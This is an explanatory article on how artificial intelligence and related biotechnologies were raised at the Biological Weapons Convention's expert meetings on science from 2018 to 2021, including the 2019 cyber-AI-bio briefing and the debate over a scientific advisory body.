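# Artificial intelligence and biology at the Biological Weapons Convention's science meetings, 2018–2021

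## How the treaty reviews science, and the 2018 meeting on genome editing

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. By the end of 2018, 182 countries had joined it as States parties. From 2018 to 2021 they held three short expert meetings on new science and technology, each called MX2. These meetings were the treaty's dedicated forum for discussing tools such as artificial intelligence (AI), which chemists and biologists were by then using in their ordinary work.

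The treaty's ban depends on the purpose for which an agent is made or kept. Under Article I, a State party may not make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends, nor the equipment to deliver them as weapons. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so it covers even an organism that nobody could have made in 1972 if somebody makes it for a hostile use. Governments still have to know what laboratories can do before they can judge whether their laws and controls are adequate. Article XII provides for a conference to review how the treaty is working and requires that review to take new scientific and technological developments into account. These review conferences meet about every five years and can make decisions for the treaty as a whole.

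Few institutions support the treaty between conferences. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has a handful of staff in Geneva. In a message to the members in December 2018, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the treaty "institutionally weak", with no provisions to verify compliance and no operational capacity to respond to an attack. The message appears in *The 2018 Meeting of States Parties* (2018) from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil society network whose observer, Richard Guthrie, reported on each day of the 2018 meetings.

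The treaty also has no standing scientific body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has had a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) since 1998. According to Tang (2018), in *Overview of the SAB's Report to the 4th Review Conference*, the board has 25 independent experts, who serve at most two three-year terms. They report to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes their reports to its Executive Council with a response.

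Review conferences meet only every five years, which makes it hard for them to keep up with biology. In 2012 researchers showed that CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, could be used as a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. The Seventh Review Conference had ended the previous December, and the Eighth did not open until November 2016, when laboratories around the world were already using the method. States parties had held yearly meetings since 2003 to try to fill such gaps, and a secretariat paper for the 2012 session, Biological Weapons Convention (2012), listed advances in genomics and in the study of proteins. Guthrie concluded that many topics in the 2012–2015 round came back each year without much progress. Switzerland (2017) pointed to the number of papers in which governments had asked for a dedicated science review, and to the similarities between their proposals. The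 president of the Eighth Review Conference had proposed a working group on science, an idea close to the advisory body that members debated in 2021, but in December 2017 states parties settled for something smaller.

### The mandate of December 2017

The Eighth Review Conference had failed to agree on a work programme and left the job to the next Meeting of States Parties, the treaty's annual meeting. According to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017), members set aside eight days each year from 2018 to 2020 for five Meetings of Experts, followed at least three months later by a four-day Meeting of States Parties. MX2, the expert meeting on science and technology, received two of the eight days. The other four meetings dealt with cooperation, national laws, response to attacks and strengthening the treaty.

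MX2 had a fixed agenda. Delegates were to review new developments and identify their benefits and risks, "with a particular attention to positive implications". They were also to discuss how to assess and manage biological risk, and a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. Genome editing was the special topic for 2018. The last item covered any other relevant science. The agenda did not mention AI, though its wording allowed it.

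The phrase about positive implications is best understood in light of an older dispute over Article X, which covers sharing biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The dispute came up again at the first of the August 2018 expert meetings, two days before MX2 opened, according to BWPP's *The 2018 Meetings of Experts* (2018). Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that often takes joint positions, called for full and non-discriminatory implementation. Britain and the United States answered that they refuse very few export licences. Brazil and Iran replied that some companies never consider certain exports because they expect a refusal, so counting refusals understates the problem. Guthrie saw two views of the treaty behind this disagreement. Some delegates treat it as a security agreement whose bans should not unduly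 hinder peaceful work, while others give every article equal weight. Governments that hold the second view have some reason to be wary of a science review that dwells on danger, because it can lead to tighter export controls.

All the meetings could reach conclusions only by consensus, which gives each State Party a veto. Under this rule, only a meeting's report carries the agreement of the states present, and Guthrie expected these reports to be "essentially procedural", recording who attended, who spoke and what was on the agenda. The chair writes a summary on personal authority; it appears in an annex and has no official status. A working paper gives the view of whoever submits it. A Guest of the Meeting is an independent expert whom the chair invites and whose views do not commit any state. Side events take place outside the formal session. To become a decision for the whole treaty, an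 idea from MX2 had to pass through the Meeting of States Parties and then win consensus at the Ninth Review Conference.

### Two days in August 2018

The first MX2 met in Geneva on 9 and 10 August 2018 under Pedro Luiz Dalcero of Brazil, whose appointment became public only two days before. Møller (2018), the head of the UN's Geneva office, opened the meeting. In *Réunion d'experts MX2*, he told delegates that new science would bring great benefits to public health and food security, and quoted the Secretary-General's warning that the same science was also speeding up the design of new weapons. He spoke of "frontier technologies" in general and did not name AI.

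The session on new developments began with working paper WP.5, the United States' *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (2018). Three scholars outside the diplomatic service, Gigi Gronvall, Diane DiEuliis and Amanda Moodie, wrote it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Senior scholar Gigi Gronvall, PhD, presents emerging biotechnologies paper* (2018). They granted that CRISPR could help with what past weapons programmes had attempted, such as making germs deadlier or harder to diagnose. But they judged that the hardest parts of making a weapon were still keeping the agent stable, producing it on a large scale and delivering it effectively, whatever technique produced the agent. They concluded that progress in gene editing by itself "may have a limited impact on the overall BW risk".

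They were more worried about gene synthesis, the chemical manufacture of DNA to order. Laboratories could by then synthesise the genome of almost any mammalian virus, and the sequences of most known human viruses were in public databases. Researchers had already rebuilt poliovirus, the 1918 influenza virus and, most recently, horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Turning a synthetic genome into a live virus still took expertise and time, but the authors warned that safeguards based mainly on controlling access to existing pathogens "may be insufficient", and noted that not every DNA supplier screened its orders and customers.

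Michael Imperiale, of the University of Michigan, then spoke as a Guest of the Meeting. He had chaired the US National Academies panel that wrote *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a study for the US government on how to rank worries about new biological techniques. BWPP's *MX2* (2018) lists the four factors he proposed for judging how much concern a capability deserves. The US paper draws on the same study and fills them in:

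- usability of the technology, meaning what it can do and how readily people can put it to use;
- usability as a weapon, or how feasible it would be to weaponise the result and how much damage it would cause;
- capability of actors, which covers their expertise, their resources and the size of organisation they would need;
- potential for mitigation, from deterring an attack to recognising it, tracing it to the perpetrator and dealing with the consequences.

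A capability can score high on one factor and low on another. The US paper's examples are an agent that a laboratory can create but that is very hard to deliver, and an agent for which a medical countermeasure already exists. The scheme is not tied to any particular technology, so software that helps to design an organism would fit under the first factor, and also under the third if it reduced the expertise an actor needs. Guthrie's reports do not mention anyone at the meeting applying the scheme to such software.

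Genome editing had its own session on the second day, with papers from Switzerland, Australia, Britain and Iran. The Netherlands gave the most concrete threat assessment. In BWPP's *MX2 wraps up scientific developments, look to MX3 on national implementation* (2018), Guthrie reports that the Dutch considered an attack with a naturally occurring organism more likely over the next five years than one with an engineered organism. France agreed. Guthrie doesn't give the evidence behind this judgement, but it fits what others presented to the meeting. The United States argued in its paper that the difficulty lay in production and delivery, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had found that in most cases it was still simpler to obtain bacteria and viruses from nature or from a supplier than to synthesise them. All three judgements were about the techniques of 2018, while the American warning about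 gene synthesis was about where those techniques were heading, so a government could accept both the warning and the Dutch forecast.

Other speakers pointed out that editing also helps researchers develop countermeasures, and that its precision could complicate a forensic investigation after an attack. A long series of presentations dealt with codes of conduct, including a joint proposal from China and Pakistan. Iran, with Article X in mind, insisted that no code should impose limits inconsistent with the treaty. Risk assessment got the least time of any item on the first day. After the two opening presentations, only ten delegations spoke on new scientific developments, at a time when the treaty had 181 members. Guthrie called the small number of delegations willing to speak on science a challenge the members had to face.

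### AI in the meeting's papers

Guthrie's reports on the two days do not mention AI. The working papers are a better test of whether the subject came up, because a paper could discuss AI without being read aloud.

The United States paper does not mention AI or machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, but three passages touch on related topics. One says that the convergence of gene editing with other technologies, "such as nanotechnology and automation", could ease production and delivery and so raise the risk of misuse. Convergence here means combining separate fields so that new things become possible. Another says that re-engineering a microbe's metabolism to make drugs or toxins takes "sophisticated tools for rational design and complex computation". The paper treats this need for computation as one of the things that make the work hard, and does not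 consider what would happen if the computation became easy. The third mentions that DNA companies were increasingly offering customers design services or design tools.

Switzerland's paper, WP.2, came up in two sessions. According to BWPP, the Swiss delegation spoke about genome editing and "DNA origami", the folding of DNA strands into three-dimensional shapes that can carry a chemical payload. BWPP's account doesn't mention AI, though the paper may contain material that delegates didn't hear in the sessions. BWPP describes the background documents that the secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, prepared for each expert meeting as collections of treaty provisions, understandings from earlier meetings and information on the unit's own activities. That description doesn't mention AI or a survey of new technology.

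AI entered the meeting's documents through the chemical weapons treaty. A secretariat note circulated the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists that note as WP.7. The report's original edition has a section on big data, informatics and AI. The board noted that chemists had used AI since the 1950s and that its potential had grown greatly with deep neural networks. It listed uses such as predicting the properties and toxicity of chemicals, discovering new ones and designing routes to synthesise them. Most of the section is about tools for inspectors, such as software that matches a sample to a reference database or recognises munitions in a photograph. One sentence covers the danger, which is the "dual-use potential" of AI analysis and design to open up procedures for making toxic chemicals.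 (Dual-use knowledge or tools can serve both peaceful and hostile ends.) The board recommended that the OPCW's staff keep watching the field. It also remarked that industrial fermentation with engineered microbes may be harder than security discussions often suggest, because it depends on informatics, automation and much laboratory characterisation.

All this concerned chemistry and the chemical treaty, but the board also urged joint expert discussions on areas where the two treaties overlap. The paragraphs it cited as relevant include the whole section on AI. Members of the board were in Geneva that week. At an OPCW side event at 9 a.m. on 10 August, before the day's formal session, Tang showed a slide that listed "informatics and artificial intelligence" among the fields of growing relevance to the chemical treaty. Later that day the OPCW addressed MX2 itself and, by Guthrie's account,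 spoke about how science advice reaches decision makers. AI had thus appeared in the papers and at a side event, but no delegation is on record as having raised it. A briefing on the subject came a year later.

### The Meeting of States Parties, December 2018

MX2 adopted its report on the afternoon of 10 August. Himmel (2019) quotes a passage from the report that describes the security implications of genome editing as "uncertain and difficult to predict". According to the passage, editing could make biological weapons easier to acquire but could also help to counter them. The passage very probably comes from the chair's annex, since the body of such a report is procedural.

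Dalcero also drew up proposals for the Meeting of States Parties in December, and Lentzos summarises them in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*. Dalcero found general agreement that the treaty's members should keep new technology under review, but advised them to concentrate on risk assessment and the code of conduct, the two subjects where their approaches were closest. He thought these offered the best prospect of an agreed result on science at the next Review Conference. He did not rule out working groups alongside MX2.

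There was little time at the December meeting to discuss any of this. Members owed some $236,000 in contributions, and the shortfall had cut the formal session from four days to three. The chairs of the expert meetings presented their results on the remaining day, informally and without interpreters. Negotiation of the final report ran past midnight. Its key sentence on the five expert meetings reads: "No consensus was reached on the deliberations including any possible outcomes". Guthrie, who followed the talks, blamed the Iranian delegation and wrote that China and Russia, which had often sided with Iran, were visibly frustrated.

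Lentzos also blamed the working method. She argued that consensus had become a demand for unanimity, and that the result was usually the least that anyone would accept. She suggested a report that would highlight the proposals everyone supports and also record those that fail to win consensus, but the members kept the existing form. MX2 met again in the summer of 2019 under its December 2017 mandate, with no agreed finding from its first year to build on.

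## The 2019 briefing on AI, digital security and biology

The second MX2 met in Geneva on 31 July and 2 August 2019. Ninety-six delegations took part, and states submitted seven working papers, down from twelve the year before. The chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, moved the agenda item on any other relevant science to the start of the programme. According to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019), Eleonore Pauwels of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, spoke under this item as a Guest of the Meeting. She discussed the convergence of digital technology, AI and biology. The meeting's substantive work therefore opened with a subject that no delegation is recorded as raising in 2018.

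Nikolaichik said he wanted delegates to have "the freshest information" from other forums and to hear about possible trends. Richard Guthrie, who again wrote the daily reports for BWPP, noted that the new order was "not without controversy". The Trench's *Experiences of a student at the Meetings of Experts* records the student's impression that most delegations did not mind. Neither account connects the disagreement with AI. Pauwels and the speakers from the OPCW and the World Health Organization took up most of the morning because delegates asked each of them several rounds of questions.

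### What Pauwels presented

Pauwels began *Cyber-AI-Bio Convergence* with eight "cyberbiosecurity vulnerabilities". Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological data, laboratories and supply chains against digital attack. Two of the vulnerabilities concern laboratories, where intruders could break into automated facilities or steal data from bench equipment connected to the cloud. Three concern medicine: new treatments that depend on patients' genetic data, software that patients use to manage their care, and devices such as artificial organs that run on code. The other three are the theft or manipulation of research data in general; health, wildlife and farming records, which reveal where the carriers of disease are; and AI itself, which an attacker could influence.

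She then showed a figure from a primer on deep learning in genomics, which Zou and colleagues had published that January. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In genomics, researchers train a network on DNA sequences whose properties they know, such as whether a sequence helps switch on a gene in a certain type of cell. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the known answers. Researchers can then use the network on sequences that nobody has tested. Doctors hope to use such predictions to find the genetic causes of disease. This is relevant to weapons because a tool that predicts what a sequence does can also help somebody choose a sequence that has a particular effect.

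She next discussed automated laboratories, where robots carry out steps that people used to do by hand. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions remotely through software, and machines run the experiment and return the data. Biofoundries use similar equipment to design, build and test engineered organisms in repeated rounds. All of these laboratories make experiments faster and easier to repeat, but a customer might order harmful work, and an outsider might break into the system.

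Pauwels connected these elements in a diagram that runs from a source of data, through generating, recording, curating, analysing and sharing the data, to modelling, engineering and a product. A new medicine could follow this path from a hospital's patient samples to a factory. An intruder could copy valuable data at any stage, or change it so that later stages go wrong. An early change may be hard to notice because everything after it depends on the altered data.

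Pauwels grouped the risks under three headings. Seven entries deal with biosecurity, all concerning the misuse of genomic data. Four of them are about making or altering pathogens, and another is about aiming an agent more precisely at its target. Six entries deal with digital security, such as unauthorised access, theft of data or analytical tools, and deliberate falsification. One of these, "transferring data securely to the correct end users", is worded as a task, and the risk is presumably failing to do it. The third heading, cyber-biosecurity, combines the two fields. The entry that best fits it is an attack on automated biological computing systems or on the supply chains of biotechnology companies. Pauwels did not rank the risks on her slides by likelihood or by how hard they would be to carry out.

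Her last example was an "adversarial attack" on medical AI. In such an attack, someone slightly alters the data a system receives, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the system gives a wrong answer. For example, a program that reads medical scans might miss a tumour.

Only the deep-learning figure and the modelling and engineering stage of the diagram present AI as an aid to biological design. The entries about altering pathogens also relate to biological design, but in them Pauwels wrote about genomic data and did not mention AI. When she linked AI to a specific risk, it was always as the target of an attack. Most of the eight vulnerabilities and all of the digital security entries are likewise about the safety of data, devices and laboratories. Judging by the slides, delegates heard mainly about protecting biology's digital systems and much less about software that could help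 someone make a weapon.

A press account suggests that she went further in her talk than in her slides. *Experts Face BWC Tensions, Developments* (Mackby, 2019), an article in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, describes "one U.S. presentation" on threats linked to cybersecurity. The speaker reportedly warned that automated laboratories could help somebody enhance a pathogen, that malware using AI could ruin vaccine stocks, and that machine learning could be turned against a hospital's medical records. In the last two examples, AI has a different role, as the attacker's tool against digital systems.

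This was very probably Pauwels's talk. The official report records no technical presentation by the US government at MX2, though the American delegation introduced a working paper on assessing risks and benefits. The two other guests also came from American institutions, but Katie Bowman of the US National Academies spoke about frameworks for judging risk, and Nancy Connell of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security spoke about technologies that might reduce catastrophic biological risks. Some doubt remains because Mackby was covering all five expert meetings, and the threat to vaccine stocks does not appear on Pauwels's slides. If the talk was hers, "U.S." describes the institute where she worked, since she was a guest and did not speak for the US government.

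### The fuller argument in "Bio Plus X"

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had published a longer study of the subject four months earlier. In *Bio Plus X*, Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) studied how AI, robotics and 3D printing might affect the development, production and use of biological weapons. Pauwels had written one of their three background papers, and they cite her other work repeatedly. They treat convergence as a matter of degree, in which fields move closer together and some merge while others overlap only in particular uses.

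Brockmann and his SIPRI co-authors set out three risks from AI, two of them about weapon design, which Pauwels's slides had mostly left out. One was a weapon that would harm only certain people, because of their genes or the state of their immune systems. A US National Academies study had suggested that this old fear might become more realistic as health data spread and AI improved. Brockmann and his co-authors doubted that the risk was urgent, because such a weapon would take a great deal of money and expertise, and an attacker who wanted to kill a particular person would have much simpler means.

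The second risk is that machine learning could help someone work out which changes would make a pathogen more dangerous. The briefing described this as possible "at least theoretically", but a design is only information. An attacker would still have to make a live virus and produce it in quantity, the hurdles that the American paper had named in 2018. The attacker would also need somewhere to do the work, although the briefing noted that cloud laboratories might weaken this requirement.

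Their third risk is the theft of genetic and health data from the companies that collect and analyse them. The likely culprits are ordinary criminals interested in fraud, extortion or industrial espionage. The data would be useful to terrorists mainly for developing the targeted weapon, so the danger from terrorists depends on how feasible that weapon is.

3D printing could supply laboratory equipment, living tissue for tests and parts for delivery devices. In each case, SIPRI researchers found that an attacker would usually have an easier route, since much of the equipment was already on sale online, often without controls. They rated the risk from 3D printing as moderate. They were more concerned about its effect on export controls, because a printing file can be emailed across a border without passing through customs. Robots also pose a risk because they take over manual steps and so reduce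 the need for skilled workers. Open-source software had made robots easier to program, although they still worked far better in an orderly laboratory than outdoors.

Arguments about how alarmed to be depend largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a procedure and cannot get from written instructions. If machines could supply this skill, many more people could attempt what only trained teams had managed. As of March 2019, Brockmann and colleagues judged that the expertise needed was still "significant" and kept most actors out, and they warned against exaggerating the effect of the new technologies. They also thought AI could help with defence by picking up early signs of an outbreak, forecasting where a disease would spread and speeding up the detection of engineered organisms. Its value as evidence was less certain. The independent expert Ralf Trapp told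 them that the UN Security Council, for example, might not accept a finding about an attack if nobody could explain how the software had reached it.

They concluded that governments were poorly equipped to deal with these combinations, partly because the treaties and control regimes were much less connected to one another than the technologies were. They recommended that the treaty's members put convergence on their agenda and set up a scientific advisory board. Pauwels's talk put convergence on the agenda for one morning.

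### The Swiss workshop and the working papers

Before Pauwels spoke on 31 July, delegates could hear about AI at a Swiss breakfast side event on the third Spiez Convergence workshop, held in 2018. The workshop series began in 2014, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs it with a research centre at ETH Zurich. The workshops bring together scientists, companies and officials to judge whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions.

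The student from The Trench attended the side event and recalled a detailed outline of the workshop, followed by technical questions about the new technologies and their implications. The laboratory's staff had already summarised the findings for the chemical weapons treaty's review conference the previous November. In that summary, *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, Mogl and Schmidt (2018) described AI as a way to make sense of very large amounts of data, provided that researchers had it and enough computing power. Most of their examples came from chemistry, such as predicting how well a reaction would work or suggesting structures with better properties. They added that somebody still had to find and put in place "reliable safeguards".

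Mogl and Schmidt asked whether people might use cloud laboratories for hostile purposes and whether the laboratories might become targets for remote attack. Unlike Pauwels, they gave the two questions equal space. They also noted that, since the first workshop, discussion had moved from materials and equipment to information, automation and remote manufacturing. This matters for the treaties because governments have long experience of controlling goods and much less of controlling data and services. Mogl and Schmidt saw dangers in the change but thought it could also offer new ways to check compliance. They thought non-state groups still faced obstacles in materials, costs, spreading an agent and tacit knowledge.

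The workshop reports do not commit the Swiss government. Schmidt and Mogl wrote in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016* that the laboratory alone was responsible for the report on the second workshop. But Switzerland included conclusions from the 2018 workshop in its working paper for MX2, WP.2, which gave them a state's backing. CBW Events lists the four-page paper in *Switzerland and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of Swiss documents on the treaty.

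The record of what delegations said about their papers contains little on AI. In BWPP's *The conclusion of MX2 and a look to MX3 on national implementation* (2019), Guthrie reports that the Swiss spoke about the Spiez conclusions and new findings on the long-term effects of CRISPR, which might change the balance of risk and benefit. Australia discussed synthetic biology and possible policy responses in WP.4, and Iran discussed codes of conduct and the general review of science in WP.5. Guthrie doesn't mention AI in his account of these presentations, although the papers may cover more than the delegations read out. The chair's summary of the same session similarly lists synthetic biology, genome editing, metabolic engineering and gene drives (techniques for spreading a gene through a wild population), and mentions AI only under the item on which Pauwels spoke.

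### What the chair recorded

Nikolaichik gave AI two paragraphs in his summary. He wrote that the meeting had discussed the convergence of "cyber technologies, artificial intelligence and biotechnologies" and its huge impact on health, medicine, industry and agriculture. Information and new technologies had become much more widely available. States parties recognised important benefits but also possible misuse and consequences for biosecurity. As a response, he recorded closer work between experts on digital security and biosecurity, with tools suited to the area where their fields overlap. He added that all States parties should share widely in the benefits, and that nobody should restrict the exchange of relevant knowledge and equipment. Some states wanted this agenda item to focus on positive developments.

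These paragraphs are the closest the 2019 meeting came to a collective statement on AI, though like the rest of the chair's summary they had no official status. It is hard to know whose views they contain, because the chair did not attribute the arguments and the procedural report lists only who spoke. Fourteen States parties, including Botswana, Brazil, China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, spoke under the item, and the European Union made a statement. The item also covered presentations by the OPCW and the World Health Organization, so some of the fourteen may not have spoken about AI.

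Later accounts have made the states' part in this discussion look more definite than it was. In SIPRI's yearbook, Lentzos wrote that States parties recognised some convergences between biology and digital technology as "game changers" that would affect the world for good and ill. Her source is the daily report, in which Guthrie presented the phrase as part of "a distillation of key points" from the presenters or other participants. He did not name the speaker, who may have been Pauwels, a diplomat or somebody else in the room. In the same passage he recorded, also without naming a speaker, the point that machine learning can sometimes be the best defence against machine learning used on digital systems.

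*Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2019), by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors such meetings, refers to "hybrid security threats" from the combination of AI, biotechnology and digital technology. The group also reports, again without naming a speaker, an acknowledgement that the international community still understood these threats poorly. These accounts agree that the subject made an impression, but none records a delegation proposing a measure on AI beyond the closer cooperation in the chair's summary.

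### Security and access

The chair's warnings, one about misuse and the other against restrictions, came from a disagreement that ran through all five expert meetings. According to Mackby, developed countries spoke of the potential for bioterrorism. The United States and others were concerned about an "implementation gap": one State party in three had no law against possessing or transferring biological weapons, and one in four had not prohibited their development or production. On this view, new tools increase the number of people who could do harm while many governments lack the laws to stop them. Britain and others also pointed to their existing work under Article X. Britain described a £500 million-a-year programme against malaria.

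The Non-Aligned Movement saw the failure in how states carried out Article X. Venezuela renewed the group's 2018 call for full and non-discriminatory implementation, and asked members to address cases in which states had denied requests. The group complained of restrictions on medicines, vaccines, materials and equipment for peaceful use. It accepted that the technology could be misused, but objected to treating that possibility as a reason to limit exchange among countries that had all accepted the same ban. The chair similarly recorded the argument that dual use should not become a pretext for holding back science and technology, especially from developing countries. According to Mackby, Iran and Venezuela would not agree to individual proposals unless members considered all the issues together.

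Not all countries fit this division. An African delegation said it feared that terrorists might use the Ebola outbreak in the Congo to spread the disease to neighbouring countries. China, India and Russia described programmes in which they provided the help.

AI makes the disagreement harder to settle because much of what matters is information. Protecting a hospital's data or a laboratory's control system against intruders benefits the owner in any country, which may explain why the chair could record closer work on digital security without recording an objection. But who may receive genomic data, use a cloud laboratory or download a design file is the kind of decision the Non-Aligned states distrust when exporting countries make it alone. Pauwels's entry on sending data securely to "the correct end users" touches on both security and access, because engineers can make the transfer secure,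 but somebody has to decide which users are correct.

All three speakers invited as Guests of the Meeting came from American institutions, and when delegates discussed the report, one delegation asked for researchers from a wider range of regions. Nikolaichik replied that the invitation process was open and encouraged every State party to nominate guests. Anja Kaspersen of the UN's disarmament office recalls in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2019 Global Forum on Scientific Advances Important to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2020) that 20 young researchers from developing countries did attend MX2 that summer, with European Union funding, and then spent two days discussing science and technology.

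Kaspersen spoke on 2 December 2019 at a science forum that the center and her office held in Geneva the day before the annual Meeting of States Parties. The organisers wanted to tell delegates about advances that affected the treaty. They held sessions on gene drives, on agriculture and animal science, and on how the treaty deals with new science, but none on AI.

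## The 2021 meeting and the proposals for a scientific advisory body

COVID-19 delayed the third MX2 by a year, to 1 and 2 September 2021. Many delegates watched online, and some speakers sent recordings. The agenda was unchanged, according to UNODA, so anyone who wanted to raise AI could have done so. But this was the last MX2 before the Ninth Review Conference, due in 2022, and the chair, Kazuhiro Nakai of Japan, wanted delegates to move from exchanging views towards agreement. Richard Guthrie's series of reports on that summer's meetings, which begins with BWPP's *MX1 on cooperation and assistance* (2021), quotes Nakai's call for "tangible and concrete outcomes" from the conference. The proposal that drew most attention at MX2 was for a body to give the treaty scientific advice.

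### Convergence and AI in 2021

India gave a technical presentation on the convergence of technologies. Guthrie covers it in half a sentence and doesn't name the technologies India discussed. Two years after Pauwels's briefing, a talk on convergence could easily have included AI, but Guthrie's summary of the meeting doesn't mention AI. In his preview of the meeting, he singled out biology and chemistry as an example of convergence.

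India's later statements don't suggest that AI was a priority. At the Meeting of States Parties that November, its ambassador spoke about MX2 and discussed scientific advice and codes of conduct (Sharma, 2021, *Statement delivered by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma, Permanent Representative of India*). The government expert who followed him described India's biosafety rules and its guidelines for COVID-19 research (Jain, 2021, *Statement by Dr. Nitin Jain, Department of Biotechnology, at 2020 BWC Meeting*). Neither mentioned AI or convergence.

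The treaty's secretariat had organised informal webinars during the delay, including two on MX2 topics in October 2020 and June 2021. The Trench's *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube* lists the ideas governments put forward on these topics. Germany and Russia each proposed a way of reviewing science, the United States discussed the governance of new technology, and China and Japan discussed codes of conduct. InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC webinar on Review of Developments in the Field of Science* names two talks from June, one on a code of conduct and one on scientific advice. Neither account mentions AI, although both are selective and a speaker may have touched on it. AI therefore appears to have been marginal in 2021, and less visible than in 2019.

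Much of the remaining time went to laboratory safety and codes of conduct. China, Pakistan and Brazil presented the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary set of principles that institutions can use to write their own codes for scientists. Lentzos reports that many states wanted the Review Conference to endorse the guidelines, though Sharma said in November that India would find it difficult to support adopting any particular set.

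### The chemical weapons board as a model

Proposals for a scientific body are almost as old as the treaty. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces them back to 1980, when Argentina suggested periodic evaluations of new science. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union proposed an advisory panel in 2001.

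The expert meetings had not removed the need for a scientific advisory body. Revill and his co-authors cite complaints that a network of science academies collected in 2016 about earlier meetings. The complaints were that members fixed the topics years ahead, non-specialists and policy questions took up too much of the discussion, and invited scientists often did not explain what their work meant for the treaty. MX2 repeated part of this pattern with AI. The 2019 meeting heard an expert, but nobody was responsible for following up on what she said.

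The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board does have such a job under the chemical weapons treaty. The Director-General chooses its members from people whom governments nominate and sends the board specific questions, though the board can also suggest subjects itself. When it needs knowledge its members lack, it invites guests, holds workshops or sets up a temporary working group. It described one such group, on biological toxins, to MX2 in 2021.

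The model has had problems. Revill and colleagues cite research by Katie Smallwood, who found that some members had become very close to their national delegations. Turnover has also caused difficulty. In 2009 the Director-General extended the terms of five members to avoid a severe gap in expertise.

But the main obstacle to copying the board is that the biological treaty has no Director-General. Its Implementation Support Unit had three staff. Members would therefore have to decide who chooses the experts, who asks them questions and who acts on the answers.

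### The rival designs

At MX2 in 2019, Germany made a detailed proposal, co-sponsored by the Netherlands and Sweden, for a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum. The forum would have been a closed panel of 21 people, with seven from each of the treaty's three regional groups: the Western, the Eastern European and the Non-Aligned. A roster of up to 20 further experts from each group would have supported the panel. Because every group would have had the same number of seats, a country in a large group would have had less chance of a place than one in a small group.

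Russia had wanted a Scientific Advisory Committee since 2015 and brought an updated text, WP.4, to the 2021 meeting. Its 2016 version was close to the German design. Britain and the United States had proposed something different in 2016, a group to which every State party could send experts. So had Finland, Norway and Sweden, which means that Sweden supported an open group in 2016 and a selected panel three years later. Revill and colleagues give the main terms of each proposal:

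| Proposal | Members | Chair | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (2016 text) | 20 experts, appointed by the regional groups for five years | Chosen by the members | Five days a year |
| Germany, Netherlands, Sweden (2019) | 21 experts, seven from each regional group, for five years | Chosen by the members | Five days a year, before the expert meetings |
| Britain (2016) | Government experts from any State party | A scientist agreed by States parties | One week each spring |
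| United States (2016) | Experts from any State party, probably one or two each | The treaty's annual chair | Once a year in person, otherwise by email and teleconference |

UNIDIR had also surveyed the treaty's members. Of 183 governments, 42 replied, and 39 of those called a review body important or essential. Twenty-three preferred a limited number of participants, while 12 preferred some form of open group. The Western and Non-Aligned countries were each divided on this. Revill and colleagues warn that the replies are not statistically representative, and governments interested in the subject were presumably more likely to answer. UNIDIR also conducted the study jointly with the treaty's secretariat and the German government, which had its own proposal under discussion.

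So many papers dealt with scientific advice in 2021 that Nakai gave them a separate discussion. He had already held informal consultations in August and circulated a chart comparing the proposals. UNIDIR's researchers presented three options: a selected panel, an open-ended group and a hybrid of the two. Switzerland said the apparent choice between two models was becoming a search for a balance between including everyone and keeping the group manageable.

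The United States submitted WP.7, with a report on workshops that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group in Washington, had run with US government funding. Jenifer Mackby of the FAS presented the findings as a Guest of the Meeting. The workshops found "broad support" among States parties for a more structured advisory process, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Meetings of Experts* (2021). The partnership helped to host the workshops, and its source for saying that delegates received the paper well is the FAS. But BWPP, which had no part in the project, also records several speeches in favour of a hybrid. Speakers who supported an advisory process also agreed on some general criteria, such as independence, a technical focus and a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines.

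### How each design would cope with AI

Revill and colleagues name machine learning among the technologies converging with biology. Many of the strengths and weaknesses they describe matter more for AI because it changes so fast.

A small panel can examine a new issue quickly, but only once someone has given it a question. If only review conferences could set the questions, a development in AI a year after one conference would go unexamined for four years, until the next. The annual Meeting of States Parties could act sooner, provided that diplomats noticed the subject and agreed on it by consensus. It would be fastest to let the experts choose the questions themselves. Revill and colleagues doubted that the treaty's members would accept this, although 33 of the 39 governments that responded on this point thought the experts should have an important or essential part in setting priorities.

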